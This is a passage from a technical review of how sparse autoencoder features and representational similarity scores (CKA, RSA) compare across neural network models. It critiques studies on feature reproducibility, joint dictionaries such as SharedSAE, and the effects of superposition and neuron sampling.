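Their experiments with artificial data tested dictionaries of the wrong size. With 80 true features and 160 entries, the SAE recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two SAEs agreed with each other at only 0.77. SAEs can use spare entries differently in each run, so low agreement between them doesn't mean that they missed the true features. With 800 true features and 80 entries, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60, because there were too few entries to represent all the features.

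Studies disagree about whether TopK SAEs are the most consistent. Song and colleagues tested seven types of SAE, and TopK was among the two most consistent. But Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs, the original type with a sparsity penalty, were more stable than TopK on GPT-2, and they note that earlier studies with smaller ReLU dictionaries had found over 90 percent of features shared. The studies differ in models, dictionary sizes and tuning, so the type of SAE may not explain their different results.

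### More training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether more data makes features reproducible in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched the features of each to those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" is the percentage of features that get the same match from the encoder as from the decoder, and "shared" also requires both cosines to pass 0.7. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits active entries across a batch of inputs instead of for each input.

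| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 | 83.5 | 28.9 |

Reconstruction needs far less data. One measure of it is the fraction of the model's next-token performance that remains when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. In one BatchTopK configuration, this was 0.979 with 5 million tokens and 0.987 with 500 million. So an SAE can rebuild activations almost as well as the reference while sharing very few of its features under the strict criterion.

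These figures may overstate how reproducible the features are, because they don't come from a test of different SAE seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, since the numbering would then be arbitrary. The SAEs probably had a common starting point, which makes matches easier to get. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, has a similar problem, because DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed.

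More data alone doesn't solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as the reference SAE here, and still found only 42 percent of features shared on Pythia-160M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge with more data, but only if all the best solutions contain the same features and training finds one of them. The experiments with different seeds cast doubt on those conditions.

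### Matches between untrained models

The controls so far show how matching can miss what two models share. SAEs trained on models with random weights test whether matching can also suggest shared concepts where there are none. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. A language model then described a sample of features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict which tokens activate them.

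In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues also replaced a trained model's token embeddings with random vectors, drawing a new one each time a token appeared. The descriptions were then barely better than guessing. Interpretable features therefore seem to depend on consistent structure in the input, but not necessarily on the model having learned anything.

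Suppose two untrained networks with different random weights receive inputs that are already sparse combinations of features. Multiplying the inputs by a random weight matrix changes the features' directions but not their strengths, as with any linear map. If the networks' SAEs recovered these strengths, every feature would have a perfect match by activation. Real transformers aren't linear, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result this explains.

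Heap and colleagues didn't match features between models, but their finding matters for studies that do. Features in the random models tend to respond to one or a few particular tokens, much like the features that Wang and colleagues matched best between Pythia and Mamba. A matched pair of comma features could reflect little more than both models receiving commas as input. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread grows in later layers of trained models but not in random ones, so matches between late-layer features that respond to many different tokens are better evidence of learned concepts.

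A useful null baseline would match SAEs from two untrained models initialised with different seeds. Lan and colleagues came close when they matched a trained Pythia-70M with a randomised copy and found few pairs. But in Heap and colleagues' tests, SAE features from random models of that size had relatively poor descriptions, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed as model size increased. Lan and colleagues' check may therefore underestimate how many matches the input alone would produce in larger models.

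### Reading a match rate between two models

If two models represented exactly the same things, their features should match about as often as features from two SAEs trained on the same model, not 100 percent of the time. Suppose 42 percent of features recur when a researcher retrains the SAE on one model, and 38 percent have a match in another model. Retraining alone leaves 58 percent of features without a match, so the 62 percent that are unmatched across models don't show that the models differ in 62 percent of their concepts. Only the 4-point gap could be evidence of a difference between the models, and it could be noise unless several SAE seeds give a similar gap.

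The match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same model is a fair reference only if it is measured in the same way as the rate between models. Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent comes from comparing directions, so it can't serve as the reference for a study that correlates activations. Dictionary size, sparsity, training data, probe set and threshold should also be the same. The researcher should measure the same-model rate for both models, since an unstable dictionary in just one of them could lower the match rate between them. The rate between models can still exceed the same-model rate if the study searches more layers in the second model, because each feature then has more possible matches.

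For average correlations, one can also subtract the null baseline $b$ and divide what remains of the cross-model score $m_{AB}$ by what remains of the same-model score $m_{AA}$:

$$\frac{m_{AB} - b}{m_{AA} - b}$$

This calculation gives about 0.80 for Mamba and 0.87 for a second Pythia model, using Wang and colleagues' figures and a baseline of 0.196. These are fractions of the similarity that survives retraining the SAE, not percentages of shared concepts. They might be lower if the baseline came from matches between untrained models.

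To claim that two models differ on a particular concept, researchers need to check whether that concept's feature recurs when they retrain the dictionary on the same model. If the feature recurs in all eight retrained dictionaries on one model and appears in none of eight on another, the models probably differ, at least in how they represent the concept. If the feature appears only in the original dictionary and in none of the eight retrained on the same model, its absence from the other model's dictionaries is not evidence that the models differ.

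## Using one dictionary for several models

When researchers train a separate dictionary for each model and match the entries afterward, a mismatch can come from the SAE training runs rather than from the models. They can avoid this by using one set of entries for all the models, so that each entry has the same number in every model. They can train one dictionary on all the models at once, translate the models' activations into a common space and train an SAE there, or carry a finished SAE from one model to another with a linear map. None of these approaches guarantees that an entry has the same meaning in every model, so researchers still have to test whether it responds to the same inputs.

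### Training one dictionary jointly

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder adds up contributions from all the models' activations $x_m$ to get one list of strengths $z$, and a separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activations from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{enc}x_m + b\Big), \qquad \hat x_m = W^m_{dec}z + b_m$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert x_m - \hat x_m\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i\sum_m \lVert d^m_i\rVert$$

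Here $d^m_i$ is the decoder direction of entry $i$ in model $m$. Researchers mainly use crosscoders to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. If an entry's decoder direction is long in one model and has almost no length in the other, they count the entry as exclusive to the first model.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues designed universal SAEs for vision models in 2025. Each training step picks one model at random, computes feature strengths from its activations, and uses those strengths to rebuild the activations of every model. The loss is the total reconstruction error.

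*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a joint dictionary on four language models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with one to two billion parameters. The models have different tokenizers, so the token-by-token matching described earlier would not work. Instead, the paper cut each text into short windows that decode to the same characters in all four models, and recorded each model's activation at the end of each window. In 93 percent of cases, the window was a single token in every model.

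Each model has its own encoder and decoder for a dictionary of 32,768 entries, of which 128 are active at a time. In about half of the training steps, the four models' encoder outputs jointly determine which entries are active. In the rest, the output of one randomly chosen model determines them. Ognev and colleagues scale the four outputs to the same length before adding them, because otherwise Gemma's much larger activations made up 93 percent of the total. Apart from a small term that revives unused entries, the loss is

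$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m, \hat x_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat x_{m\to m'})$$

where $N$ is the number of models and $E$ is the squared error relative to the size of the target. The second sum is the cross-reconstruction error, which measures how well one model's strengths rebuild another model's activations.

### What a joint loss encourages

A joint dictionary trained without cross-reconstruction can use one entry for two unrelated features. Suppose only model A represents commas and only model B represents French text. One entry can encode commas in A and French in B, and the dictionary can still reconstruct each model's activations perfectly from that model's own entry strengths. Cross-reconstruction discourages this, because a comma in A would then add the French direction to the reconstruction of B.

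Ognev and colleagues tested this by removing the cross-reconstruction term in a smaller run. Each model's reconstruction from its own entry activations hardly changed, falling from 94.5 to 94.3 percent of what a separate SAE achieves. But the median correlation between two models' activations of the same entry fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the variance explained across models fell from 0.60 to 0.04. A joint dictionary can therefore reconstruct every model well even if its entries don't mean the same thing in each.

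A drawback of cross-reconstruction is that it can combine different concepts in one entry, because it encourages entries that predict the other model's activations. If A has a feature for dogs and B has one for fur but none for dogs, B's fur feature helps predict A's dog feature, so the loss can be lowest when one entry encodes both.

The crosscoder's sparsity penalty can cause the opposite mistake, making a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Suppose an entry has strength 1 whenever a feature is present, and the feature's direction in model B has length $\beta$. The best length $n$ for the entry's decoder direction in B minimises

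$$(\beta - n)^2 + \alpha n$$

so $n = \beta - \alpha/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the length is zero, and the feature appears to be missing from B even though B represents it weakly.

A feature that is equally strong in both models can also end up in two exclusive entries. If its direction has length 1 in each model, one shared entry adds $2\alpha$ to the penalty, and so do two exclusive entries together, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared entry. A limit on the number of active entries does favor it, because it uses one active entry instead of two. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) is about errors of this kind.

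### Testing SharedSAE one model at a time

If all the models jointly determine which entries are active, their activations will correlate partly because the same entries are active in each model at the same time. Ognev and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements with each model's encoder selecting its own entries. They also trained a universal SAE and SPARC, an earlier joint dictionary with cross-reconstruction, on the same data.

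The first column below is the mean share of variance each method explains. The second is the median correlation between two models' activations of the same entry. The third is the median number of inputs, out of the 50 that activate an entry most strongly, that are the same in both models.

| Method | Variance explained | Correlation | Shared top inputs (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.831 | 0.43 | 13.5 |
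| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.79 | 31.5 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.00 | 28 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.00 | 0 |

SPARC had a higher median correlation than SharedSAE when entries were selected jointly (0.94 versus 0.90), but a lower one when they were selected separately. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the universal SAE and SPARC, because the last two columns use less-trained versions of both than the first column does.

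Some of SPARC's entries do correlate across models, despite its overall median correlation of zero. Gemma's encoder selected only 7,719 different entries, while OLMo's selected 31,097. Model pairs that include Gemma are compared on a small set of frequently active entries, where the median correlations are 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs include thousands of rarely active entries, which bring the overall median down to zero.

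SharedSAE's 0.79 is slightly above the 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues found when they matched two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds. SharedSAE's joint loss trains the entries to agree, which separate SAE training doesn't do, so the higher score doesn't mean that different models resemble each other more than Qwen resembles itself.

Several controls make chance an unlikely explanation for the agreement. On an average token, all four encoders selected 59 entries in common out of 128. Shuffling entries among others of similar frequency reduced this overlap to about 3 and the median correlation to nearly zero. The main results also held on Wikipedia text, although the dictionary was trained on a different collection of web pages.

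Ognev and colleagues then checked whether entries that looked exclusive to one model really were. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 entries looked exclusive. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did, while 497 were shared and most of the rest were too rare to classify. From all the entries that looked exclusive on the longer text, the researchers took the 66 with the weakest evidence of sharing and measured the encoders' responses without limiting the number of active entries. Of these, 41 were shared and 24 responded in just one model. Short probe sets and activity limits can therefore greatly exaggerate how many features are exclusive.

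One experiment tested whether a model can use a dictionary that it didn't help to shape. SharedSAE was trained on three models and frozen, and then an encoder and decoder were fitted for the fourth. On average, the fourth model reached 97.9 percent of the variance explained by its own separate SAE, and the median correlation was still 0.79. This is better evidence than the original joint training, because the dictionary's entries can't have been combined to suit the fourth model. But the new encoder still learns to reproduce the other models' selections, so it could select the entry for dogs by detecting a correlated property such as fur.

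The evidence is weaker that the models use the shared entries in similar ways. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly entries affect each model's output, and these scores had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. The arrangement of decoder directions was also only modestly similar between models, with an SVCCA score of 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs. Descriptions of entries transferred well between models, but the test covered 100 entries, and only about 17 percent of the shared descriptions were clear enough in at least one model to be included.

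### Adapters into a common space

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, separated the translation between models from the dictionary. For each of four language models, they trained a linear adapter that maps activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions, and another that maps them back. Small networks shared by all the models process the activations on the way in and out. If $E_m$ is the whole path into the common space and $D_m$ the path back, training aims for

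$$D_m(E_m(h_m)) \approx h_m, \qquad D_n(E_m(h_m)) \approx h_n, \qquad E_m(h_m) \approx E_n(h_n)$$

The first two conditions are reconstruction within and across models. For the third, a contrastive loss moves two models' representations of the same text closer together and representations of different texts further apart. Kim and colleagues then froze the adapters and trained a single TopK SAE, with 32,768 entries and 32 active at a time, on points from the common space.

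The overlap between two models on the same text is the number of dictionary entries active in both, divided by the number active in either. It was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair of the four models, which means each pair shared about 24 of the 32 entries active in each model. The overlap was just as high for a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, which was connected later without changing the common space or the SAE.

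Kim and colleagues compare this overlap with a chance level of about 0.001. That baseline is probably too low because it ignores that some entries are active much more often than others. A more basic problem is that the adapters place the same text at nearly the same point, whichever model it comes from, and an SAE gives nearby points similar codes whether or not its entries correspond to meaningful features. Even a random dictionary might show considerable overlap in this space, so it would make a better baseline.

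Kim and colleagues compared the inputs that activate an entry most strongly in different models. They report a median overlap of 0.57 over 590 "candidate features", which make up 1.8 percent of the dictionary's 32,768 entries. They don't explain how they chose these candidates, so the median can't be taken as typical of the whole dictionary. The two examples they print, for cardinal numbers and nationalities, come from the entries with high overlap.

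Kim and colleagues also screened the candidate models before training. They fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B and tested whether the mapped activations could identify the matching text among 4,096 options. Four of the nine candidates passed, with success rates of at least 98.6 percent, and the other five scored below 5 percent. The results therefore show only that models with a good linear map to Llama can share a dictionary. Gemma-3-4B was rejected, although the smaller Gemma-3-1B worked well in SharedSAE. Failing the test may depend more on the chosen layer or the linear map than on which concepts a model has.

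As a control, Kim and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each model and compared the damage from replacing activations with SAE reconstructions. The shared SAE kept 94 to 99 percent of the separate SAEs' improvement over replacing the activations with zeros, but zeros are a very low baseline. The shared SAE still increased next-token prediction error by 0.19 to 0.40, two to six times as much as the separate SAEs did.

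### Carrying an SAE over with a linear map

If a linear map $T$ turns activations of model B into activations of model A, an SAE trained on A can read B as well:

$$z = \sigma(W^A_{enc}\,T h_B + b)$$

Chen, Merullo and colleagues transferred SAE features between pairs of models by fitting a map $T$ between their activations (*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025). Researchers can fit $T$ on activations alone, without a loss that encourages particular features to agree. Agreement between individual features is then better evidence of shared concepts than it is in a jointly trained dictionary.

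Instead of training an encoder for Gemma, Ognev and colleagues also tried using a linear map to connect it to a frozen dictionary trained on the other three models. They mapped Gemma's activations into Qwen's coordinates, used Qwen's encoder and decoder, and mapped the result back. The median correlation with the other models was 0.72, not far below the 0.79 of an encoder trained for Gemma. Reconstruction fell much further, from 98 to 69 percent of what Gemma's own SAE achieves. A linear map can therefore largely preserve when features are active while losing much of the activation itself.

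The simplest such map is a rotation. McCann, an independent researcher, studied it in a 2026 LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, and a preprint, *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. Both describe the same unreviewed experiments, so they count as one piece of evidence. The experiments used small transformers trained to check brackets and nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds.

McCann trained an SAE on one Pythia model and applied it unchanged to the others. In the later layers, its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. After a rotation fitted to a single batch of activations, the same SAE explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

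The triangle of features in network A, described at the start, shows why an unrotated SAE fails. If another network has the same triangle rotated by 180 degrees, its feature 1 lies at (−1, 0). Given this input, an SAE trained on A activates features 2 and 3 at half strength, but not feature 1. Rotating the activations back makes the SAE activate feature 1 instead.

McCann also found very similar decoder directions without any rotation, which is puzzling. According to the preprint, McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and paired entries by the cosine between their decoder directions. For Pythia, the cosines averaged 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. McCann used the rotation only later, when applying one SAE to another model's activations.

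These cosines are hard to reconcile with McCann's argument that the rotations between models are indistinguishable from random ones. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would make corresponding directions almost perpendicular, and even the closest of several thousand unrelated directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoder directions changed little during training. The Pythia data came to only about 65,000 tokens for both training and evaluation, compared with 5 million in the smallest run by Ghosh and colleagues. Comparing the trained decoders with their starting weights, or repeating the experiment with different SAE seeds, would test this explanation.

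The post lists the study by Lan and colleagues among those that report raw decoder cosine as evidence for shared features. McCann's result doesn't undermine their study, though, because they paired features by activation and used scores that rotation doesn't change.

Good reconstruction after rotation isn't strong evidence of shared features either. In the bracket networks, reconstruction explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance in the rotated activations. It also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise that had the same average and covariances as real activations but none of their individual features. Most of the recovery could therefore come from matching the layers' overall variance.

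*Features of SAEs are universal* proposes that two models have "the same feature" if a rotation matches their residual spaces. This definition is too broad, because such a rotation carries over every direction, including those that represent nothing. For individual features, a better test is whether the same dictionary entry is active on the same inputs after rotation. In Pythia, the average correlation was 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, and 15 to 51 percent of features had a correlation above 0.5. Since both models use the same SAE, these mismatches can't come from training two dictionaries with different seeds. They could come from real differences between the models, or from small errors in the rotation that push an entry above or below its activation threshold.

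## When whole-layer scores hide shared features

Two networks can represent exactly the same features and still get a low whole-layer score. Networks A and C from the start of this report are a mild example. They hold the same three features in different arrangements, and their CKA is 0.89. Liu and colleagues worked out how far the score can fall when a layer holds many more features than it has neurons.

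### What the scores measure under superposition

Liu and colleagues assume that a layer with $m$ neurons responds to each input with $y = Az$. Here $z$ lists the strengths of $n$ features, each column of $A$ is one feature's direction, and $m$ is smaller than $n$. They also assume that the features are uncorrelated, with zero mean and equal variance. Two networks with the same features then have the same $z$ for every input and differ only in the matrices $A_a$ and $A_b$, which compress those features into neurons.

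RSA and linear CKA both begin with the similarity of two inputs within one layer. For inputs $i$ and $j$, the dot product of the layer's responses is

$$y_i^\top y_j = z_i^\top A^\top A\, z_j = z_i^\top G\, z_j, \qquad G = A^\top A$$

$G$ has a row and a column for every feature, and each entry is the dot product of two features' directions. The diagonal entries are the directions' squared lengths, and the others measure how much different directions overlap. If all directions were perpendicular and had length 1, the similarity between two inputs in the layer would depend only on their features. In superposition some directions must overlap, so an input with only feature 1 can look similar to an input with only feature 2.

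On a large probe set, both scores approach the cosine between the two networks' tables:

$$\mathrm{RSA} \approx \mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\langle G_a, G_b\rangle}{\lVert G_a\rVert_F\,\lVert G_b\rVert_F}$$

(This is the version of RSA that correlates dot products instead of distances.) The features affect the scores only through their variances and correlations, which the second assumption fixes in advance, so the scores measure only how similar the two compressions are.

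Rotation doesn't change dot products, so networks A and B have the same $G$ and score 1. The directions of features 1 and 2 have a dot product of −0.5 in A and −1 in C. The formula gives A and C a score of 0.84. This differs from the earlier 0.89 because the features now vary independently instead of appearing one at a time.

### A thousand features in a hundred neurons

Calculating a number for larger networks requires an assumption about how the two compressions are related. Liu and colleagues assume they are unrelated, with every entry of $A_a$ and $A_b$ drawn independently from a normal distribution.

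Suppose both networks compress the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons, and the entries have variance 1. The squared length of a feature's direction then averages 100 in each network, so the 1,000 diagonal entries contribute 1,000 × 100 × 100, or 10 million, to the numerator. The overlaps between directions are positive or negative at random in each network, so their products cancel on average. But the denominator squares the overlaps, which prevents them from cancelling. There are 999,000 of them, and each adds about 100, for a total of 99.9 million. The diagonal adds another 10.2 million. The expected score is therefore about 10 / 110.1, or 0.09, even though the networks share every feature. In general,

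$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

which is 100/1,101 here. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 features with layers of various widths, averaging over 200 random pairs of compressions for each setting, and the results closely matched their predictions. Linear regression does no better. One network's 100 neurons cover only 100 of the 1,000 dimensions in which the features vary, so they explain about 10 percent of the variance in the other network's neurons.

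The random directions account for part of the effect. With 1,000 neurons, each of 1,000 features could have its own perpendicular direction, but the formula still gives only 0.50.

### Sharing fewer features and scoring higher

Now suppose each network has 1,000 features, but only a fraction $u$ of them also occur in the other network. For layers with $m_a$ and $m_b$ neurons, the same calculation gives

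$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_a}{m_a+1001}\cdot\frac{m_b}{m_b+1001}}$$

A low score can come from a small $u$ or from narrow layers, and the score alone can't tell a researcher which.

In simulations, Liu and colleagues kept one layer's width fixed, varied the other's from a third of that width up to the same width, and let the networks share 70 to 100 percent of their features. In the setting where 5 percent of the features are active at a time, the first layer has about 450 neurons. If the second has 150 neurons and the networks share every feature, the formula gives a score of 0.20. If the second also has about 450 neurons but the networks share only 70 percent of their features, the score is 0.22. Liu and colleagues use the term rank inversion for cases like this, where the pair that shares fewer features gets the higher score, and they also found it in their simulations.

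Rank inversion complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks resemble each other more, which could mean they learn more of the same features. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may instead compress their features less. But a wider network may also represent more features, so its compression might not change much. Researchers can't correct the score for compression because nobody knows how many features a real layer contains.

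### When the features can still be recovered

Networks can have a low score of this kind and still retain all the information about their features. Compressed sensing, the theory of rebuilding sparse signals from a small number of measurements, shows that all the features can be recovered from the neurons if only a few features, $k$ out of $n$, are active at once and the compression roughly preserves the distances between sparse inputs. A random compression usually preserves these distances if the number of neurons is at least some constant times $k \ln(n/k)$.

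The exact constant isn't known in general, so Liu and colleagues use 1 as a reference point. With 1,000 features, 16 active features then require about 66 neurons, and 32 require about 110. A layer of 100 neurons would therefore be wide enough for 16 active features but slightly too narrow for 32. Its expected CKA with another such layer is 0.09 in both cases, because the formula doesn't include the number of active features, $k$.

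The theory covers recovery when the compression is known, but an SAE has to learn the feature directions from activations. Liu and colleagues trained networks to compress and rebuild 1,024 artificial features, using the true features as targets. Wherever recovery was possible, the features recovered from one network predicted the other network's neurons almost perfectly, while predictions from the first network's neurons got worse as compression increased. They then trained a separate SAE on each network's activations alone. The two SAEs' features predicted each other much better than the neurons did, and nearly as well as the theory allows.

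These SAEs had an advantage because they had exactly as many entries as there were features and kept the correct number active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results on artificial data. Three of the four SAE types tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features even when recovery is possible in principle.

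### Mixed neurons and neuron matching

Superposition also lowers neuron-matching scores, as Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show. Suppose a neuron in one network responds equally to $n$ uncorrelated features of equal variance, and a neuron in another responds to just one of them. Their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

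If a neuron mixes uncorrelated features equally, its correlation with a neuron devoted to one of them is 0.58 for three features and 0.50 for four. A neuron that mixes four features would therefore fail Gurnee and colleagues' test for universal neurons, even if every other network had a neuron devoted to one of the four.

Longon and colleagues prove that a one-to-one matching score reaches its maximum only if each neuron mixes the same features as its partner in the same proportions, ignoring sign. If a method could recover the features exactly from both networks, matching those features would give a perfect score.

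They tested this on small networks that compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For each size, they trained two networks from different model seeds and compared how the neurons mixed the features that both networks represented. Almost every neuron's best match had a correlation below 0.5. They then trained a separate SAE on each network and compared the SAE features using the soft-matching score and linear regression.

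They did the same for two image classifiers, ResNet50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer), each trained twice on ImageNet from different model seeds. The table shows how the scores changed when SAE features replaced neurons in both networks.

| Pair of networks | Soft matching | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks, 8 neurons | lower | lower |
| Small networks, 16 neurons | higher | lower |
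| Small networks, 32 neurons | higher | higher |
| ResNet50, middle layer | lower | lower |
| ResNet50, deep layer | higher | lower |
| ViT-B/16, middle layer | higher | lower |
| ViT-B/16, deep layer | higher, with a larger gain | lower |

The two networks with 32 neurons both represent nearly all 64 features, and their soft-matching score came close to 1. Longon and colleagues suspect the score fell with 8 neurons because those two networks shared few features to begin with. For ResNet50's middle layer, they suggest the features were already fairly well separated, so the SAE's errors outweighed the benefit of separating them further. This is plausible, but they have no independent measure of superposition in that layer.

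The regression results are harder to reconcile with the theory. If both SAEs had recovered the same features, one SAE's features would predict the other's almost perfectly. Longon and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the combined errors of two imperfect SAEs and to redundant entries in their dictionaries. Soft-matching scores can improve despite these errors because mixed neurons match so poorly. But the drop in regression scores shows that these SAEs fall well short of the exact recovery the theory assumes.

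### Better predictions from SAE features

Regression usually improved when Longon and colleagues predicted one network's neurons from the other network's SAE features instead of its neurons. A linear map can combine separate features into the mixtures found in the predicted neurons, so only the other network requires an SAE.

This also makes it possible to predict brain activity, for which there is too little data to train a reliable SAE. The brain data came from four people who each viewed 10,000 photographs three times in a scanner. Replacing neurons with SAE features improved predictions of activity in higher visual areas by 13.9 percent for ResNet50 and 3.5 percent for ViT-B/16. These figures are for one person, but the other three showed very similar patterns.

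Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on two families of pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP. They compared 630 pairs of layers in both directions on photographs held out from SAE training. In most cases, the first model's SAE features predicted the second model's neurons at least as well as the first model's neurons did. Their abstract also mentions language models, but the experiments cover only image models.

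The DINO and CLIP result is weaker evidence than it looks because Liu and colleagues trained the two SAEs jointly, with a cross-reconstruction term like SharedSAE's. Training therefore optimised each model's features to predict the other model's neurons linearly, which is what the test measured. The neurons had no such training. Using new photographs rules out memorisation, but the SAEs could still have learned a useful nonlinear translation between the models without separating any features. SAEs trained on each model alone, like those of Longon and colleagues, avoid this problem.

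Even a separately trained SAE might improve predictions for reasons unrelated to superposition. It usually gives the regression more inputs than the layer has neurons, and its TopK step makes those inputs nonlinear functions of the neurons. A random SAE does both without having learned any features, so its score should be the baseline. Liu and colleagues report no such control for DINO and CLIP, whose SAEs had twice as many entries as the layer had neurons. Longon and colleagues plot scores for randomly initialised SAEs, but they don't discuss how much of the improvement remains relative to that baseline.

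Other tests show that an SAE can score well without having learned its features from the data, which is why this baseline matters. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs on real activations with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they had restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known properties with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing a model's behaviour. None of these tests compares two models, so they don't show that the gains between networks are spurious.

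*SAEBench* (2025) used a different control, training SAEs on a randomly weighted language model. SAEs on the trained model did significantly better on most tests with known labels. But a classifier that used the activations without an SAE also did better on the trained model (94 against 84 percent). The SAEs' advantage could therefore come from the model's activations as much as from the dictionary.

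### Whether real compressions are independent

The predicted score of 0.09 assumes that networks compress their features in unrelated ways, which trained networks probably don't do. Under that assumption, correlations between neurons in different networks would typically be around 0.03 in the example with 1,000 features and 100 neurons. Yet Li and colleagues found first-layer neurons with correlations near 1, and Gurnee and colleagues found a small share of universal neurons in GPT-2. Liu and colleagues themselves note that some kinds of visual cell recur across individuals and species, which suggests that prominent features may reliably get their own neurons. Longon and colleagues raise the possibility that large networks arrive at similar arrangements.

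The low neuron matches in Longon and colleagues' small networks don't show how much superposition lowers CKA, since a rotation could also cause them without changing $G$. Measuring that effect requires comparing the overlaps between feature directions. A researcher can read these overlaps directly from the weights of a small network, but needs an SAE to get them from a real one.

Real features also don't have equal variance. Suppose one of the 1,000 features has 100 times the variance of each of the others, and the two compressions are still unrelated. The expected CKA rises from 0.09 to about 0.47, because that feature alone makes many pairs of inputs look similar or different in both networks. A moderately high score could therefore hide that superposition has distorted the comparison of the other 999 features. Correlations between features would also change the score, but Liu and colleagues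 leave that effect to future work.

### Recording too few neurons

A low CKA can also result from measuring only some of the neurons. This is a routine problem in neuroscience, where electrodes reach a small sample of the cells in a brain area. It can also affect model comparisons if a researcher samples neurons from a wide layer to save memory. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derived the approximate size of the error, even when the score already includes a common correction for a limited probe set:

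$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{measured}} \approx \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

$Q$ is the number of recorded neurons, and $\gamma$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the full population varies. If 1,000 dimensions have equal variance, $\gamma$ is 1,000, but if one dimension has nearly all the variance, $\gamma$ is close to 1. Suppose two populations have a true CKA of 1 and each has 1,000 effective dimensions. With 100 neurons recorded from each, the measured CKA would be 100/1,099, or about 0.09.

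This is almost the same as Liu and colleagues' result for 1,000 features in 100 neurons, and the arithmetic behind both is similar. The numerator of CKA compares neurons in one layer with neurons in the other. The denominator compares the neurons within each layer, including each neuron with itself, which is always a perfect match. With few neurons, these self-comparisons make up most of the denominator. Chun and colleagues' corrected score leaves them out.

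In Liu and colleagues' example, self-comparisons account for about 100 million of the 110 million in the denominator, so the corrected score would be close to 1, correctly indicating that the networks share all their features. But the correction works there only because every neuron is a random mixture of the same features, and neurons in trained networks may not be such mixtures. Researchers also couldn't use the score to identify the features.

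Chun and colleagues tested their correction on recordings from two monkeys, each with about 1,000 electrodes across three visual areas (V1, V4 and IT). They split the electrodes in one area of one animal into two groups, which should have a CKA of 1 on average. The standard scores were far too low and depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the corrected score was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. When the researchers compared V4 and IT with artificial networks, the standard scores kept changing as they added electrodes, up to the full set available.

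### Lowering CKA without losing accuracy

A network can also score low when nothing is missing from it and its abilities haven't changed. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, studied this with stitching, which feeds the activations of one network's early layers through a linear map into the later layers of another. If the combined network still performs well, the first network's activations contain the information the later layers need.

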